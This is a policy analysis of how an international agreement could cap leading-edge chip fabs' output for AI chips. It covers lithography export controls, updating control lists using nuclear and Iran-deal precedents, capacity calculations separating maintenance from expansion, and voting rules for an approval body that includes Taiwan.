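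The physics explains why one machine can serve both purposes. The half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a pattern, is roughly *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The aperture measures the range of angles from which the lens gathers light, and *k* depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The smallest half-pitch is therefore about 36 nm for an immersion scanner (193 nm light, aperture 1.35) and about 10 nm for a standard EUV scanner (13.5 nm light, aperture 0.33).

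A fab can get past the immersion limit by printing half the lines in one exposure and the other half in the gaps between them. Two exposures reduce the half-pitch to about 18 nm, close to what the finest wiring of a 7 nm process needs, and four can in theory reduce it to 9 nm. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip and says about a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion exposures each. SMIC's 5 nm process takes the method further, at an estimated cost 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's and with as few as 20 per cent of the chips working.

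Despite these figures, repeated exposure is efficient enough to matter, because it takes surprisingly few scanners. The American Enterprise Institute says Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips. At sixty dies per wafer, with one in five working, Huawei's suppliers would need about 133,000 wafers. If each wafer needed 100 exposures, that would be 13.3 million exposures in a year. One scanner can theoretically make at most about 2.4 million a year, so about eleven scanners running at half that rate would be enough.

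Chinese companies probably bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute bases this figure on China's 70 per cent share of ASML's immersion sales and the 129 machines shipped that year. It estimates that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafer starts. This is an upper limit because it assumes that no machine stands idle or makes older chips. Even so, Chinese fabs could use almost 80 of the 90 machines for car and television chips, as their owners had declared, and still have enough left to make Huawei's dies.

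A control list that relies on declared use cannot stop a buyer from using a new scanner as declared and moving an older one to 7 nm work. Inspectors could confirm that the new scanner was printing car chips but miss the extra 7 nm capacity.

Listing named buyers works better for a capped fab, because a fab full of scanners cannot move to another address. Listing fails when an unlisted company buys a machine and passes it on, or builds a new plant nearby. The American Enterprise Institute criticizes the US system of listing companies on these grounds, and instead proposes a presumption of denial for all advanced lithography exports to China and other countries of concern.

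Its other main proposal is to control scanners by measured capability, using wavelength, aperture, immersion and overlay accuracy. Overlay accuracy is how precisely a scanner places one exposure on top of another. It is the most useful of these measures for telling immersion scanners apart, because modern machines share the same wavelength and almost the same aperture, and a fab that exposes a layer four times needs all four patterns to line up. American and Dutch rules already use it. They first covered machines with an overlay error of up to 1.5 nm and later raised the limit to 2.4 nm.

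A scanner list should be based on capability, because officials can check that before a sale without guessing the buyer's plans. But the American Enterprise Institute's version gives no numerical thresholds. It also describes existing controls as depending on the declared use or chip generation, although it reports that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict tools above certain performance thresholds. One of its examples of the loophole is a scanner designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC was testing for 7 nm. That example comes from a news report about a Chinese-made machine, so an export control on complete scanners could not have kept it from SMIC.

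A more practical weakness is that buyers could import the components separately and assemble a scanner themselves. The institute admits this but says that controls on vital components should follow in later legislation, because assembly is slow and difficult. Complete light sources, optics and stages should be on the fab list from the beginning, because Iraq exploited a similar gap in nuclear controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group created its dual-use list in 1992 partly because Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build items on the trigger list.

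Owners can also improve a scanner's overlay after delivery. If the limit applies only to overlay when the machine leaves the factory, a buyer can order one just outside the limit and later install better stages or software. The limit should apply to the best overlay a model can reach with any upgrade on sale, and the list should also cover the upgrades.

A capability threshold still restricts honest buyers as well. A scanner precise enough for 7 nm chips is an ordinary purchase for a 28 nm fab, so a presumption of denial would hurt makers of car chips in order to restrain makers of AI chips. A fab agreement could instead put precise immersion scanners on the leading-edge list. Every sale would then need approval, but uncapped fabs that accepted later checks could normally expect to get it. On the 2024 figures, this would add 129 cases a year, or about five every two weeks.

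The Iran deal combined all three methods. Its restrictions applied to a named buyer, Iran, and its dual-use list defined machine tools by their measured accuracy. Declared use also mattered, because UN Security Council resolution 2231 exempted dual-use goods from prior approval if they were "for exclusive use in light water reactors". An agreement on fabs could also combine the three, using capability to decide which goods are sensitive, named buyers to decide when ordinary goods need approval, and declared use only as a claim for inspectors to check.

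### How the nuclear lists fell behind

A control list reflects the technology that existed when it was written. In January 2021, Khan estimated that China's most advanced chip production was a small amount at 14 nm, three generations and six years behind the leaders. The following year, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made without EUV. A 2021 list that treated EUV as the only route to advanced chips would have been out of date almost as soon as it came into force.

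The nuclear lists change more slowly but still need regular work. Between 2010 and 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed both lists in full and agreed on 54 amendments. It then set up a standing group of technical experts to propose additions, deletions and new technical limits. Many changes are small. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) describes a change to the entry on platinum catalysts for heavy-water production, which now covers only "wet-proofed" catalysts but includes those that upgrade heavy water as well as those that produce it. An exporter using the old text could apply for an unnecessary licence or fail to apply for a required one.

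Changes to control lists can take years to reach exporters. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines*, the group generally updates its lists every year but sends the consolidated changes to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. Governments may adopt the changes after the group's update or after the IAEA publishes them. The United States amended its dual-use controls in August 2023 to reflect changes the group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022 (BIS, 2023), so the 2019 changes took more than four years to enter US rules.

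For Iran, the Security Council also had to adopt each new version of the lists, as it had in August 2017. On 15 November 2019, its facilitator told members that the IAEA had published newer versions of both lists and proposed that the Council adopt them. A week later, one member put the proposal on hold, pending further consultations. Pecsteen de Buytswerve, who reported the hold, did not name the member or give a reason.

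The Council does not appear to have adopted any later version. In December 2024 Frazier still cited the tenth revision of the dual-use list, from 2017, although the IAEA had published the eleventh in October 2019 and the twelfth in July 2022. The Secretary-General's report on the end of the channel, published by the UN Security Council in December 2025, mentions no update either. A single hold, which the Council member that placed it described as a request for more talks, seems to have frozen the lists for the channel's last six years.

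The practical harm was probably modest. States submitted only eight more proposals after the hold, the amendments were mostly technical, and a government could use the catch-all for a worrying item that the old list omitted. Exporters still had to work with two versions of the list, since their national one might be newer than the Council's. A six-year freeze would matter much more for fabs, because it would span two or three generations of chips and several new scanner models.

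### An update rule that one member cannot block

The Iran deal's procedure for individual sales is a better model for updating the list, because a recommendation took effect unless the Security Council voted to reject it. The deal's own list updates had no such default, so one reluctant member could block them by not acting.

A fab agreement could instead have a committee of engineers from the member governments propose changes to both lists once a year, including deletions, and publish its reasons. The changes would take effect after sixty days unless a majority of the approval body's members voted against them, so no single member would have a veto. Under this rule, the November 2019 update would have applied by mid-January 2020 despite one member's objection.

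Governments have accepted majority votes on control lists before. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can vote to place a new substance under international control if the World Health Organization recommends it. Chemists can alter a drug molecule faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, and a list of chipmaking tools would face a similar problem because toolmakers regularly release new models.

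The drawback is that a government can be bound by a change it opposed. This would especially affect the countries whose cooperation matters most. ASML's scanners are Dutch and most EUV photoresist is Japanese, so other members could vote to restrict a product that comes mostly or entirely from one country. A majority whose companies compete with that country's might do so for commercial reasons. The Netherlands or Japan could refuse to join on such terms, and if either stayed out, the control list would achieve little. The country with the capped fab would fear suppliers tightening the cap by adding goods to the list every year. National parliaments may also dislike new obligations that take effect without their consent.

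Limiting what the committee can change would reduce these risks. The committee could add new models, adjust technical thresholds and remove obsolete entries within the four classes, but adding a new class, such as etching machines, would need every member's agreement. One member could still block a new class, leaving only the catch-all to cover that equipment. That is a weakness if chipmakers find a way to print fine patterns without a scanner. Nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the coating with a mould, is one candidate, and Canon already sells machines for it.

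## Telling upkeep from expansion in each application

A reviewer of supplies to a capped fab has to decide whether each item would maintain the fab's permitted output or increase it. The Procurement Working Group rarely faced that question. Its test was an import's purpose, because in Annex IV the E3/EU+3 and Iran agreed that Iran would not use imports for nuclear activities "inconsistent with this JCPOA". The Joint Commission's application form had spaces for an item's quantity, value, purpose and location, but none for its effect on output. Those details were enough to review a sale to a car-parts maker, which had no cap on its output, but a capped fab's reviewer would also need to know how much the item could raise production.

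American officials have not published a figure that separates operation from expansion at the Korean-owned fabs in China, but a separate American rule on subsidies does contain such a figure.

### A five per cent threshold

The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) bars companies that accept American subsidies for chip production from materially expanding their chipmaking in China and a few other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. An expansion is material if it raises a fab's capacity by more than 5 per cent above the figure in the company's agreement. Successive additions count together, since otherwise a company could raise a fab's capacity by almost 22 per cent through five increases of 4 per cent each.

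Companies commenting on the draft pointed out that a fab's actual output can be far below its designed capacity, since most fabs do not always run at full capacity. The department decided to record a baseline for each fab in the company's agreement. A fab cap would need a recorded baseline too. If reviewers judged each supply against the fab's output the day before, parts to repair a broken scanner would count as expansion.

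The Department of Commerce first proposed to count added equipment as well as added floor space as expansion. Commenters objected that fabs regularly improve the tools in their existing cleanrooms, and the final rule counts only new cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space. The department reasoned that floor space is easier to monitor than wafer starts, which fluctuate and change with routine upgrades. Three months later, it had to correct even this simpler definition to include new fabs, because the wording had seemed to cover only existing ones.

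Counting floor space would be a mistake for a cap because an operator can put much faster machines in the same room, though it may be a fair compromise for a subsidy. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that a brighter light source should let a scanner expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030, 50 per cent more than earlier models. A fab cap should therefore keep the 5 per cent threshold and the recorded baseline, but apply them to what the machines can do.

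### What five scanners can process

Suppose an agreement allows a fab 20,000 wafer starts a month. Its process needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer, so each wafer passes through a scanner 20 times. The fab has five scanners that can each expose 160 wafers an hour, and they are exposing wafers for 80 per cent of a 720-hour month. These inputs are illustrative, although the speed is the published one for ASML's NXE:3600D scanner. The number of wafers the scanners can process in a month is:

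*scanners × wafers per hour × hours × share of time in use ÷ exposures per wafer*

For this fab, that is 5 × 160 × 720 × 0.8 ÷ 20, or 23,040 wafers, about 15 per cent above the cap of 20,000. The excess does not necessarily mean the operator is planning to cheat, because four scanners could process only 18,432 wafers and the fab needs a fifth to reach the cap. Reviewers should compare the fab's capacity after the supply with the baseline of 23,040. If they instead rejected any supply that left the fab able to exceed 20,000, they would have to reject every spare part. A 5 per cent tolerance would put the limit at 24,192.

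If a field upgrade raised all five scanners to 220 wafers an hour, they could process 31,680 wafers a month. Capacity would rise by 37.5 per cent without a new machine or more floor space.

The published figures suggest that this example is somewhat extreme for a field upgrade. In *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, van Gerven reports that the NXE:3800E exposes more than 220 wafers an hour, against 160 for the NXE:3600D, and attributes the gain to more powerful wafer stages and a more efficient light source. That gain is the difference between two models, and an owner of the older one may not be able to buy all of it as an upgrade. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* describes a smaller step, an upgrade that takes the NXE:3800E itself from 195 wafers an hour to 220. This would raise the capacity of a fab with five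 of these machines from 28,080 wafers a month to 31,680, an increase of 12.8 per cent, which is still more than twice the tolerance.

The 80 per cent use figure is also open to argument. One customer's NXE:3600D has exposed just over 3,000 wafers in a day, about 78 per cent of what it could do running nonstop at 160 an hour. But the trade site SemiWiki reported in 2022 that this model was in working order about 93 per cent of the time. If the illustrative fab always had wafers waiting, its five scanners could process up to 26,784 a month, or 36,828 after the upgrade to 220 an hour. An inspector who assumed 80 per cent use would therefore underestimate the fab's capacity.

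The calculation treats the scanners as the bottleneck. In practice, a shortage of etching tools might keep output below what the scanners could support, and a scanner upgrade would then add nothing at first. Reviewers should still count the upgrade's full effect, because etching tools would not be on the proposed lists and the operator could usually buy more without approval.

### Replacements, upgrades and repairs

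The same formula gives the effect of the main kinds of application on the illustrative fab.

| Supply | Wafers a month the scanners could process | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,040 | – |
| Scanner of the same model, old one removed | 23,040 | 0 |
| Scanner of the same model, old one kept | 27,648 | +20% |
| Model with a speed of 220 in place of one old scanner | 24,768 | +7.5% |
| Field upgrade of all five scanners to 220 | 31,680 | +37.5% |
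| Service that raises time in use from 80 to 85% | 24,480 | +6.3% |

An application for a replacement scanner of the same model reveals little about output, so the reviewer mainly needs to know what will happen to the old machine. The operator should submit both serial numbers, evidence of the fault, and a date for removing the old scanner. The Iran deal's technical annex (*Annex I*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS) offers a precedent, since it required the IAEA to confirm that a centrifuge had failed or been damaged before Iran removed it.

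When a scanner wears out, the manufacturer may sell only newer and usually faster models. The NXE:3600D was 15 to 20 per cent more productive than the model before it, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. If the illustrative fab replaced just one of its five scanners with an NXE:3800E, it would exceed the 5 per cent tolerance. The operator could offset the gain by retiring another machine. For example, three new scanners and one old one could process 23,616 wafers a month, 2.5 per cent above the baseline. An application for a newer model should include a plan for offsetting the gain in this way.

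Speed alone can also understate the effect of a new model. ASML's newest "high-NA" scanners have a larger numerical aperture and can print finer patterns in one exposure. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that one of them, the EXE:5200B, exposes 175 wafers an hour. That is slower than the NXE:3800E, but a fab could use it to print a layer in one exposure instead of two. If this reduced the illustrative fab's exposures from 20 to 18 per wafer, capacity would rise by 11 per cent even if its scanners were no faster on average. The operator should therefore state the machine's speed, its overlay, and the number of exposures per wafer before and after the purchase.

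Field upgrades need the closest review because many of them are meant to raise output. Others only make a machine more reliable or reduce its power use, so a complete ban would be too strict. The operator should submit each machine's serial number and its measured speed before the upgrade, and the toolmaker should state the expected speed afterwards. Both speeds must be for the same dose, the amount of light that reaches each area of photoresist, because a scanner slows down when a layer needs more light. ASML's published speeds are based on a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. In *Annex I*, the parties to the Iran deal similarly committed to agreeing on a procedure for measuring the performance of three types of centrifuge.

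Restricting upgrades would be expensive for toolmakers and their customers. ASML (2025) combines service and field upgrades in one revenue figure, called installed base management. In the third quarter of 2026 this revenue was 3.3 billion euros, according to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen. That was 400 million euros above the company's forecast, mainly because customers wanted upgrades. Chipmakers evidently regard upgrades as a normal way to expand.

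Requests to replace worn parts can be hard to classify because a replacement may also improve the machine. Hummler, an ASML engineer, attributes an increase in the power of the company's EUV light source to a better droplet generator, a stronger laser, an improved collector mirror and better controls. An operator could order the first three as replacement parts. A request for a new mirror should therefore give its design version as well as its name, and the reviewer should treat an improved version as an upgrade.

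Orders to replace worn parts also roughly indicate how hard a fab is running. If the illustrative fab keeps to its cap, each scanner makes 80,000 exposures a month. Suppose a collector mirror lasts 800,000 exposures, or ten months. If each scanner starts to need a new mirror every eight months, the fab may be processing 25,000 wafers a month. A bad batch of mirrors or a dirty light source could also explain the early replacements, so the operator should submit each machine's exposure count with the order.

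A service contract can raise output without improving any machine. If better maintenance lets the illustrative fab use its scanners 85 per cent of the time instead of 80, capacity rises by 6.3 per cent, even though every visit was an ordinary repair. Refusing a repair because it worked too well would be unreasonable. The baseline could instead assume the highest use the machines can reach, such as 93 per cent, but that baseline would be about a third above the cap. The operator should at least have to list repairs, calibration and software changes separately, so that an upgrade could not pass as part of a maintenance package.

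### Photoresist as a measure of output

Photoresist measures output more directly than spare parts do because a fab uses some each time it coats a wafer. At two millilitres per coating, the illustrative fab needs 800 litres a month for its EUV layers if it keeps to its cap.

The fab also uses photoresist to flush its pipes, coat test wafers and redo layers that printed badly. Adding 15 per cent for these uses would bring the monthly allowance to 920 litres. These volumes are illustrative too. The approval body would need measurements from each fab, and a separate measure for dry photoresist.

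Small changes in the process can leave the allowance well above what the fab needs. Suppose the operator cuts waste from 15 to 5 per cent, uses 1.8 millilitres per coating instead of two, and switches to a product that needs 18 exposures. The same 920 litres would then be enough for about 27,000 wafers, 35 per cent above the cap. The five original scanners could process that many if they were in use 85 per cent of the time.

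At sixty chips per wafer, with 70 per cent of them working, the fab could use those 7,000 extra wafers to make nearly 300,000 unauthorised AI chips a month without exceeding its photoresist allowance. Its permitted output would be 840,000 chips a month.

A tighter allowance would cause problems for honest operators. If the fab moved to a product that needed 22 exposures, it would use about 1,012 litres a month, 10 per cent more than its allowance, without starting any extra wafers. The error grows if the fab can switch to a different type of product. SemiWiki estimated that future memory chips would need up to ten EUV exposures per wafer, half the number in the example. A fab that switched to such chips could process twice as many wafers with the same photoresist. The allowance should therefore be based on a declared product mix, and the operator should have to report any change before using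 more photoresist or starting more wafers.

A fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, affects how much photoresist it should need if the agreement caps chips, but not if the agreement caps wafer starts. To make 840,000 working chips a month, a fab would have to start about 23,300 wafers at a yield of 60 per cent, but only 17,500 at 80 per cent. If the approval body set the photoresist allowance for the lower yield and the fab achieved the higher one, the fab could make 1.12 million working chips a month, a third more than the cap.

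A new photoresist can also make scanners faster. At its rated speed of 160 wafers an hour, an NXE:3600D scanner spends 22.5 seconds on each wafer. If half of that time is exposure, a photoresist that needs 20 per cent less light would raise the speed to about 178 wafers an hour. An application for a different photoresist should therefore state the dose of light it needs, and the reviewer should treat a large reduction in dose as a field upgrade.

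Photoresist records are therefore better for catching large breaches than small ones. A fab that doubled its output would have trouble explaining its purchases, but one that exceeded its cap by a tenth could blame waste or a change of product.

### One-for-one exchange

Under an exchange rule, a supplier could send a new part or machine only if the old one was returned or destroyed. American export regulations already contain such a rule, in eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*. It lets suppliers send certain replacement parts without a licence for immediate repairs. The supplier must promptly get the old part back or have it destroyed abroad. An item that improves the machine's accuracy, capability, performance or productivity does not count as a replacement.

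The American rule also bars suppliers from sending parts to be kept for future use, but it lets them replace spares that were authorised with the original machine as the customer uses them. This would suit a capped fab, which needs some spare mirrors in stock but not a growing number.

A fab agreement would have to allow more replacement of whole machines than the American exemption does, since that exemption covers defective equipment but not equipment worn out by normal use. If a capped fab could never replace a worn-out scanner, its capacity would slowly fall below the level the agreement allowed.

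The size of the initial stock of spares also matters. Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges installed in November 2013, and the deal later put most of them in storage as spares, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Iran started with more than two spares for each of the 5,060 machines it could use for enrichment. It could make more IR-1s only when the stock had fallen to 500, and then no faster than its machines were failing. The deal also allowed continuous IAEA monitoring of the stored machines, because Iran could otherwise have used them to expand enrichment.

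Iran's newer centrifuges caused an argument about spares. By August 2017, Iran had built eight IR-8 centrifuges, although the deal allowed it to operate no more than one with uranium gas, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits*. The institute considered this a much larger stock than the deal should have allowed. A fab agreement should therefore limit the number of spare light sources, optics and stages from the start.

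Exchange works best for mirrors, laser chambers and complete scanners. It cannot work for photoresist, which the fab uses up, and it does not stop an operator from running the same machines for more hours. It also depends on a strict definition of an improvement, since a toolmaker's current version of a part is often better than the one it replaces.

### Annual allowances

With an annual allowance, the approval body would set yearly quantities of photoresist, parts and service based on the cap. The operator could then order what it needed without waiting for a decision each time. The American annual licences for the Korean-owned fabs work roughly this way, though Washington has not published a formula linking the quantities they allow to output.

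An allowance can do little to stop a surge within the year. The Department of Commerce measures capacity in wafers per year so that one busy month does not distort the figure. But if the illustrative fab had upgraded its scanners to 220 wafers an hour, it could process a full year's 240,000 wafers in less than eight months. It could then leave the agreement with four months' worth of chips made ahead of schedule.

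Smaller deliveries would help. *Annex I* includes a fallback arrangement for fuelling Iran's research reactor in Tehran, in which the six powers would supply enriched uranium oxide about five kilograms at a time. They would send more only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had mixed the previous lot with aluminium to make fuel or turned it into uranium targets, which are irradiated in a reactor to make medical isotopes. Photoresist suppliers could likewise deliver a month's allowance at a time, and only after the fab had accounted for the previous delivery. They should subtract any unused photoresist from the next delivery, or a fab running below its cap could slowly build up a reserve.

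### Review of each order

Reviewing each order separately makes sense for new scanners and upgrades, which are large, expensive and few enough for engineers to study. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV scanners at around 65 in 2026 and planned to increase it by 30 per cent for 2027. That would be about 85 machines a year worldwide, or fewer than two a week. Orders for valves and mirrors are too numerous to review individually.

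An operator could get around such reviews by splitting an upgrade into several orders. It might ask for a laser in March, a droplet generator in June and a collector mirror in September, and each could pass as a repair. Reviewers should keep a record for every scanner and compare its speed after each change with the original baseline, not with its speed after the last repair. The 5 per cent tolerance should apply to the combined effect of all changes to the fab.

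The three rules work best together. Exchange can cover worn parts and identical scanners, annual allowances can cover photoresist and routine service, and individual reviews can cover newer models and upgrades. A fab would then need a separate decision only when a supply could noticeably change its capacity.

### Better yields and denser chips

None of these rules would catch an increase in AI computing power that needed no extra supplies. If the illustrative fab improved its yield from 70 to 85 per cent, it would make 1.02 million working chips a month instead of 840,000, a rise of 21 per cent. A fab that started with a yield of 20 per cent, the lowest estimate for SMIC's 5 nm process, could double its output by reaching 40 per cent. In both cases wafer starts and photoresist use would stay the same.

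If denser or better-arranged transistors gave 30 per cent more computing power per wafer, the cap would have to fall from 20,000 wafers to about 15,400 to keep total computing power constant. A denser process may need more exposures, which would increase the fab's photoresist use, but a better design on the same process would not increase it.

Negotiators could lower the wafer cap each year to offset these gains. To set each reduction, they would need data on yields and chip designs, which chipmakers guard closely, and they would be penalising the fab's owner each time its engineers reduced the number of faulty chips. A fixed wafer cap would be easier to administer and would give the owner an incentive to reduce waste, but the computing power it allowed would grow every year.

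## Who would decide, by what vote and how fast

The Procurement Working Group is only a partial guide to who should apply the capacity test. It had seven voting members, any of which could block a sale, and it received about five applications a year. An approval body for capped fabs could also start with seven members, but most of them would be home to the applicant's competitors, and they would face thousands of applications a year if they examined every order.

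### Which governments have a stake

Four governments have jurisdiction over the main supplies: the Netherlands (scanners), Japan (photoresists), Germany (optics and lasers) and the United States (light sources and many other tools). Five host leading-edge fabs: Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China and Japan. Japan and the United States are in both groups, so a body made up of both would have seven members. Ireland, where Intel has an EUV fab, could claim an eighth seat.

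In the Iran channel, six powers judged one customer's imports. Here five of the seven members would be customers, and each would judge supplies to the others' fabs. That gives them a reason to be fair, since a government that blocks a rival's spare parts can expect the same treatment, but also a reason to trade favours.

A single European Union seat would not be enough for the Netherlands and Germany. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the EU cannot require its members to control exports of chip technology. National governments impose those controls themselves under a public security article in the EU's export regulation, as the Dutch did in 2023.

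CSIS also found that America's allies can generally restrict unlisted goods only if the buyer would use them for weapons of mass destruction or military purposes. A Japanese official might therefore have no legal grounds to refuse the export of an unlisted chemical just because it would help a fab exceed its cap. Members would have to write the body's decisions into their own export laws, as the EU did for Iran.

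Countries with neither fabs nor toolmakers still buy chips, and a cap could raise the prices they pay. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can invite other parties to debate but not to vote. Giving these countries full votes would be risky, because a government with no chip industry loses little by trading its vote for a favour on another issue. But their engineers would be good candidates for an appeals panel, since they have no national chipmaker to protect.

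### Taiwan's place in the agreement

Taiwan is the most necessary member and the hardest to seat. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI hardware, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, so a cap that left out Taiwan's fabs would achieve little. But Taiwan is not in the United Nations, and Beijing claims sovereignty over it. In 1971, General Assembly resolution 2758 recognised Beijing's representatives as the only legitimate ones for China. Beijing reads the resolution as giving it the right to represent Taiwan too, but the United States disputes that reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025).

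A copy of the Iran procedure would run into this dispute at every step. Only states could submit proposals to the Security Council, so Taiwan could not apply for approval of its toolmakers' sales. The buyer's government had to sign the end-use certificate, and Beijing could insist that a Chinese ministry sign for TSMC. China could also use its veto to keep a refusal in place, while Taiwan would have no seat on the Council. The Council would also suit the supplier countries poorly, because Germany, Japan and the Netherlands sit on it only when other states elect them.

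Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan left the agency in 1971, but inspectors still visit its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States, which the agency published as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972). Taiwan accepted wider inspections through an exchange of letters in 1998, according to *IAEA*, a page by its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. According to a document in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Taiwan 123 Agreement*, the US government holds that Taiwan's status prevents it from formally joining such treaties but that it has voluntarily taken on their commitments.

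This model gives Taiwan duties but no vote, which is acceptable for a body that runs nuclear inspections but not for one that decides whether TSMC gets its mirrors. The draft treaty's Executive Council has the same flaw, since China could block a scanner for TSMC and Taiwan would have no say.

China and Taiwan already sit together in some organisations. Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization, as a "Separate Customs Territory". *Semiconductors*, a page by the US trade representative's office, describes an annual governments' meeting on chips with almost the same members as the approval body: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the European Commission, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei") and China.

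The World Semiconductor Council, the industry body that reports to this meeting, also includes both sides. It met in the Chinese city of Qingdao in 2025, with YMTC's chairman presiding and the chipmaker UMC leading Taiwan's delegation (*WSC Joint Statement*, 2025). Beijing evidently tolerates Taiwan taking part in technical talks about chips. But these meetings only make recommendations, and China may be less willing to let Taiwan vote on whether a Chinese fab can have a machine.

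Fisheries offer a precedent for including Taiwan in binding decisions. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific includes both China and Taiwan, and Taiwan takes part in its decisions as a "fishing entity". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says Taiwan's fishing industry, one of the world's largest, has given it the leverage to expand its role in fisheries agreements. A fab agreement could similarly be a treaty outside the UN that admits "fab-hosting economies".

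The founding text should guarantee Taiwan's seat, because a seat that depends on invitations can be lost. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, until Beijing objected and the invitations stopped. Taiwan's place is not assured even in groups without China. The Taipei Times (2025) reported in December that Taiwan was not yet a full participant in Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains.

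A treaty outside the UN would bind only its members, whereas resolution 2231 bound every state. This would matter little for scanners and EUV photoresist, because almost all of them come from members, but ordinary parts could pass through a non-member.

### Four voting rules and two awkward cases

Two hypothetical cases show how voting rules differ. In the first, a TSMC fab needs a new collector mirror, and South Korea objects because Samsung would gain any orders that TSMC could not fill. In the second, an American fab wants a field upgrade that would raise its capacity 20 per cent above the baseline. Six members support it as allies or partners, and China objects.

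Commercial motives are hard to exclude even from security decisions. When Washington ended the exemption for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips* said this might help Micron, their American competitor.

| Rule | South Korea objects to the mirror | China objects to the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may block | Blocked | Blocked |
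| Five of seven votes | Approved, 6–1 | Approved, 6–1 |
| Three quarters of suppliers and of hosts | Approved, 4–0 and 4–1 | Approved, 4–0 and 4–1 |
| Secretariat applies the capacity test, with appeal | Approved | Refused |

The first rule, the Procurement Working Group's, protects China from its rivals' expansion, but it also lets any member stop a repair. The UN's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s suggest that this could happen often. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, Katzman and Blanchard (2006) explain that any member of the sanctions committee could put a hold on a contract, and that the United States often did so for goods with possible military uses.

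Many of the blocked goods were cheap parts. In January 1999, 115 contracts for oil-industry spares and equipment, worth only about $45 million in total, were on hold, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Welcome Increase in the Number of Spare Parts Contracts Approved* (1999). UN News' *Iraq* later put the total value of held contracts at $3.7 billion. Members often cited missing technical specifications or possible dual use. Some of this caution was genuine, because the UN staff who then checked goods inside Iraq were not trained weapons inspectors.

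A qualified majority solves the mirror case but fails badly on the upgrade, because the six members other than China could lift the limit for their own fabs and keep it for Chinese ones. China would have little reason to join on those terms.

Separate majorities look like a fairer compromise, and the Pacific tuna commission uses them. Under its convention, available from the legal database PacLII, members must first seek consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs three quarters of the votes in each of two chambers, and two or fewer votes in a chamber cannot defeat it. One chamber is made up of the members of a Pacific fisheries agency, and the other of all remaining commission members.

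Those chambers work because they separate the two sides of the main dispute, coastal states and distant fishing fleets. Dividing countries into suppliers and hosts would be wrong for chips, because China would be outvoted among the hosts and absent from the suppliers. Giving China its own chamber would restore its veto. Requiring a majority in each chamber would still protect the Netherlands and Germany, which the five hosts could otherwise outvote. This rule may suit decisions about the control lists better than decisions about individual sales.

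Under the fourth rule, a secretariat of engineers would decide individual cases instead of governments. It would approve the mirror because the mirror leaves capacity unchanged, and refuse the upgrade because it exceeds the 5 per cent tolerance. A government that disagreed could appeal to a panel, but it would have to show that the secretariat had miscalculated or had treated a member unfairly. The tuna convention allows appeals on similar grounds and suspends a decision while the panel reviews it. For fabs, only appeals against an upgrade should suspend delivery, because otherwise a government could temporarily block a repair by appealing.

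This rule depends on the secretariat's independence. Scher and colleagues would let each Executive Council member veto any decision by their proposed technical body, which would bring back the first rule. Most engineers with the right experience will have worked for ASML or a large chipmaker, and may still be loyal to it. Officials who control valuable permissions can also be tempted. Katzman and Blanchard report that investigators found evidence of corruption among some UN officials and contractors in the Iraq programme.

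The fourth rule is still the best for upkeep. Every member should have to agree to growth beyond the tolerance, because approving it amounts to changing the cap. One government could then stop another's expansion but not its repairs. Most disputes would shift to whether an application is for upkeep or growth, which engineers can at least calculate.

In its dispute with Washington over its Dalian fab, SK Hynix argued that filling an empty cleanroom would not add capacity because it had built the room in 2023, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). Under the capacity test, the new tools would count as expansion if they allowed the fab to process more wafers than its recorded baseline, regardless of the room's age.

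No voting rule can make a government issue an export licence. The Security Council's approval allowed Germany to sell a machine tool to Iran but did not require it to. If the same were true for fabs, a supplying country could still block any repair on its own by refusing a licence. Members should therefore have to license exports for any maintenance that the secretariat approves, unless the fab is in proven breach. The Dutch and Japanese governments might find this the hardest clause to accept.

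### A thousand applications for three plants

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated 1,000 extra licence applications a year for three plants in China, or about 333 per plant. This is a rough guide for capped fabs, because it covers only American goods but includes many tools that the proposed control lists leave out.

Suppose an agreement capped ten fabs. It might begin with fewer, since Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants make the generation of chips that most AI hardware uses, but including plants for newer processes and memory would raise the number. If each fab generated 333 applications a year, the ten would generate about 3,300, or 13 every working day.

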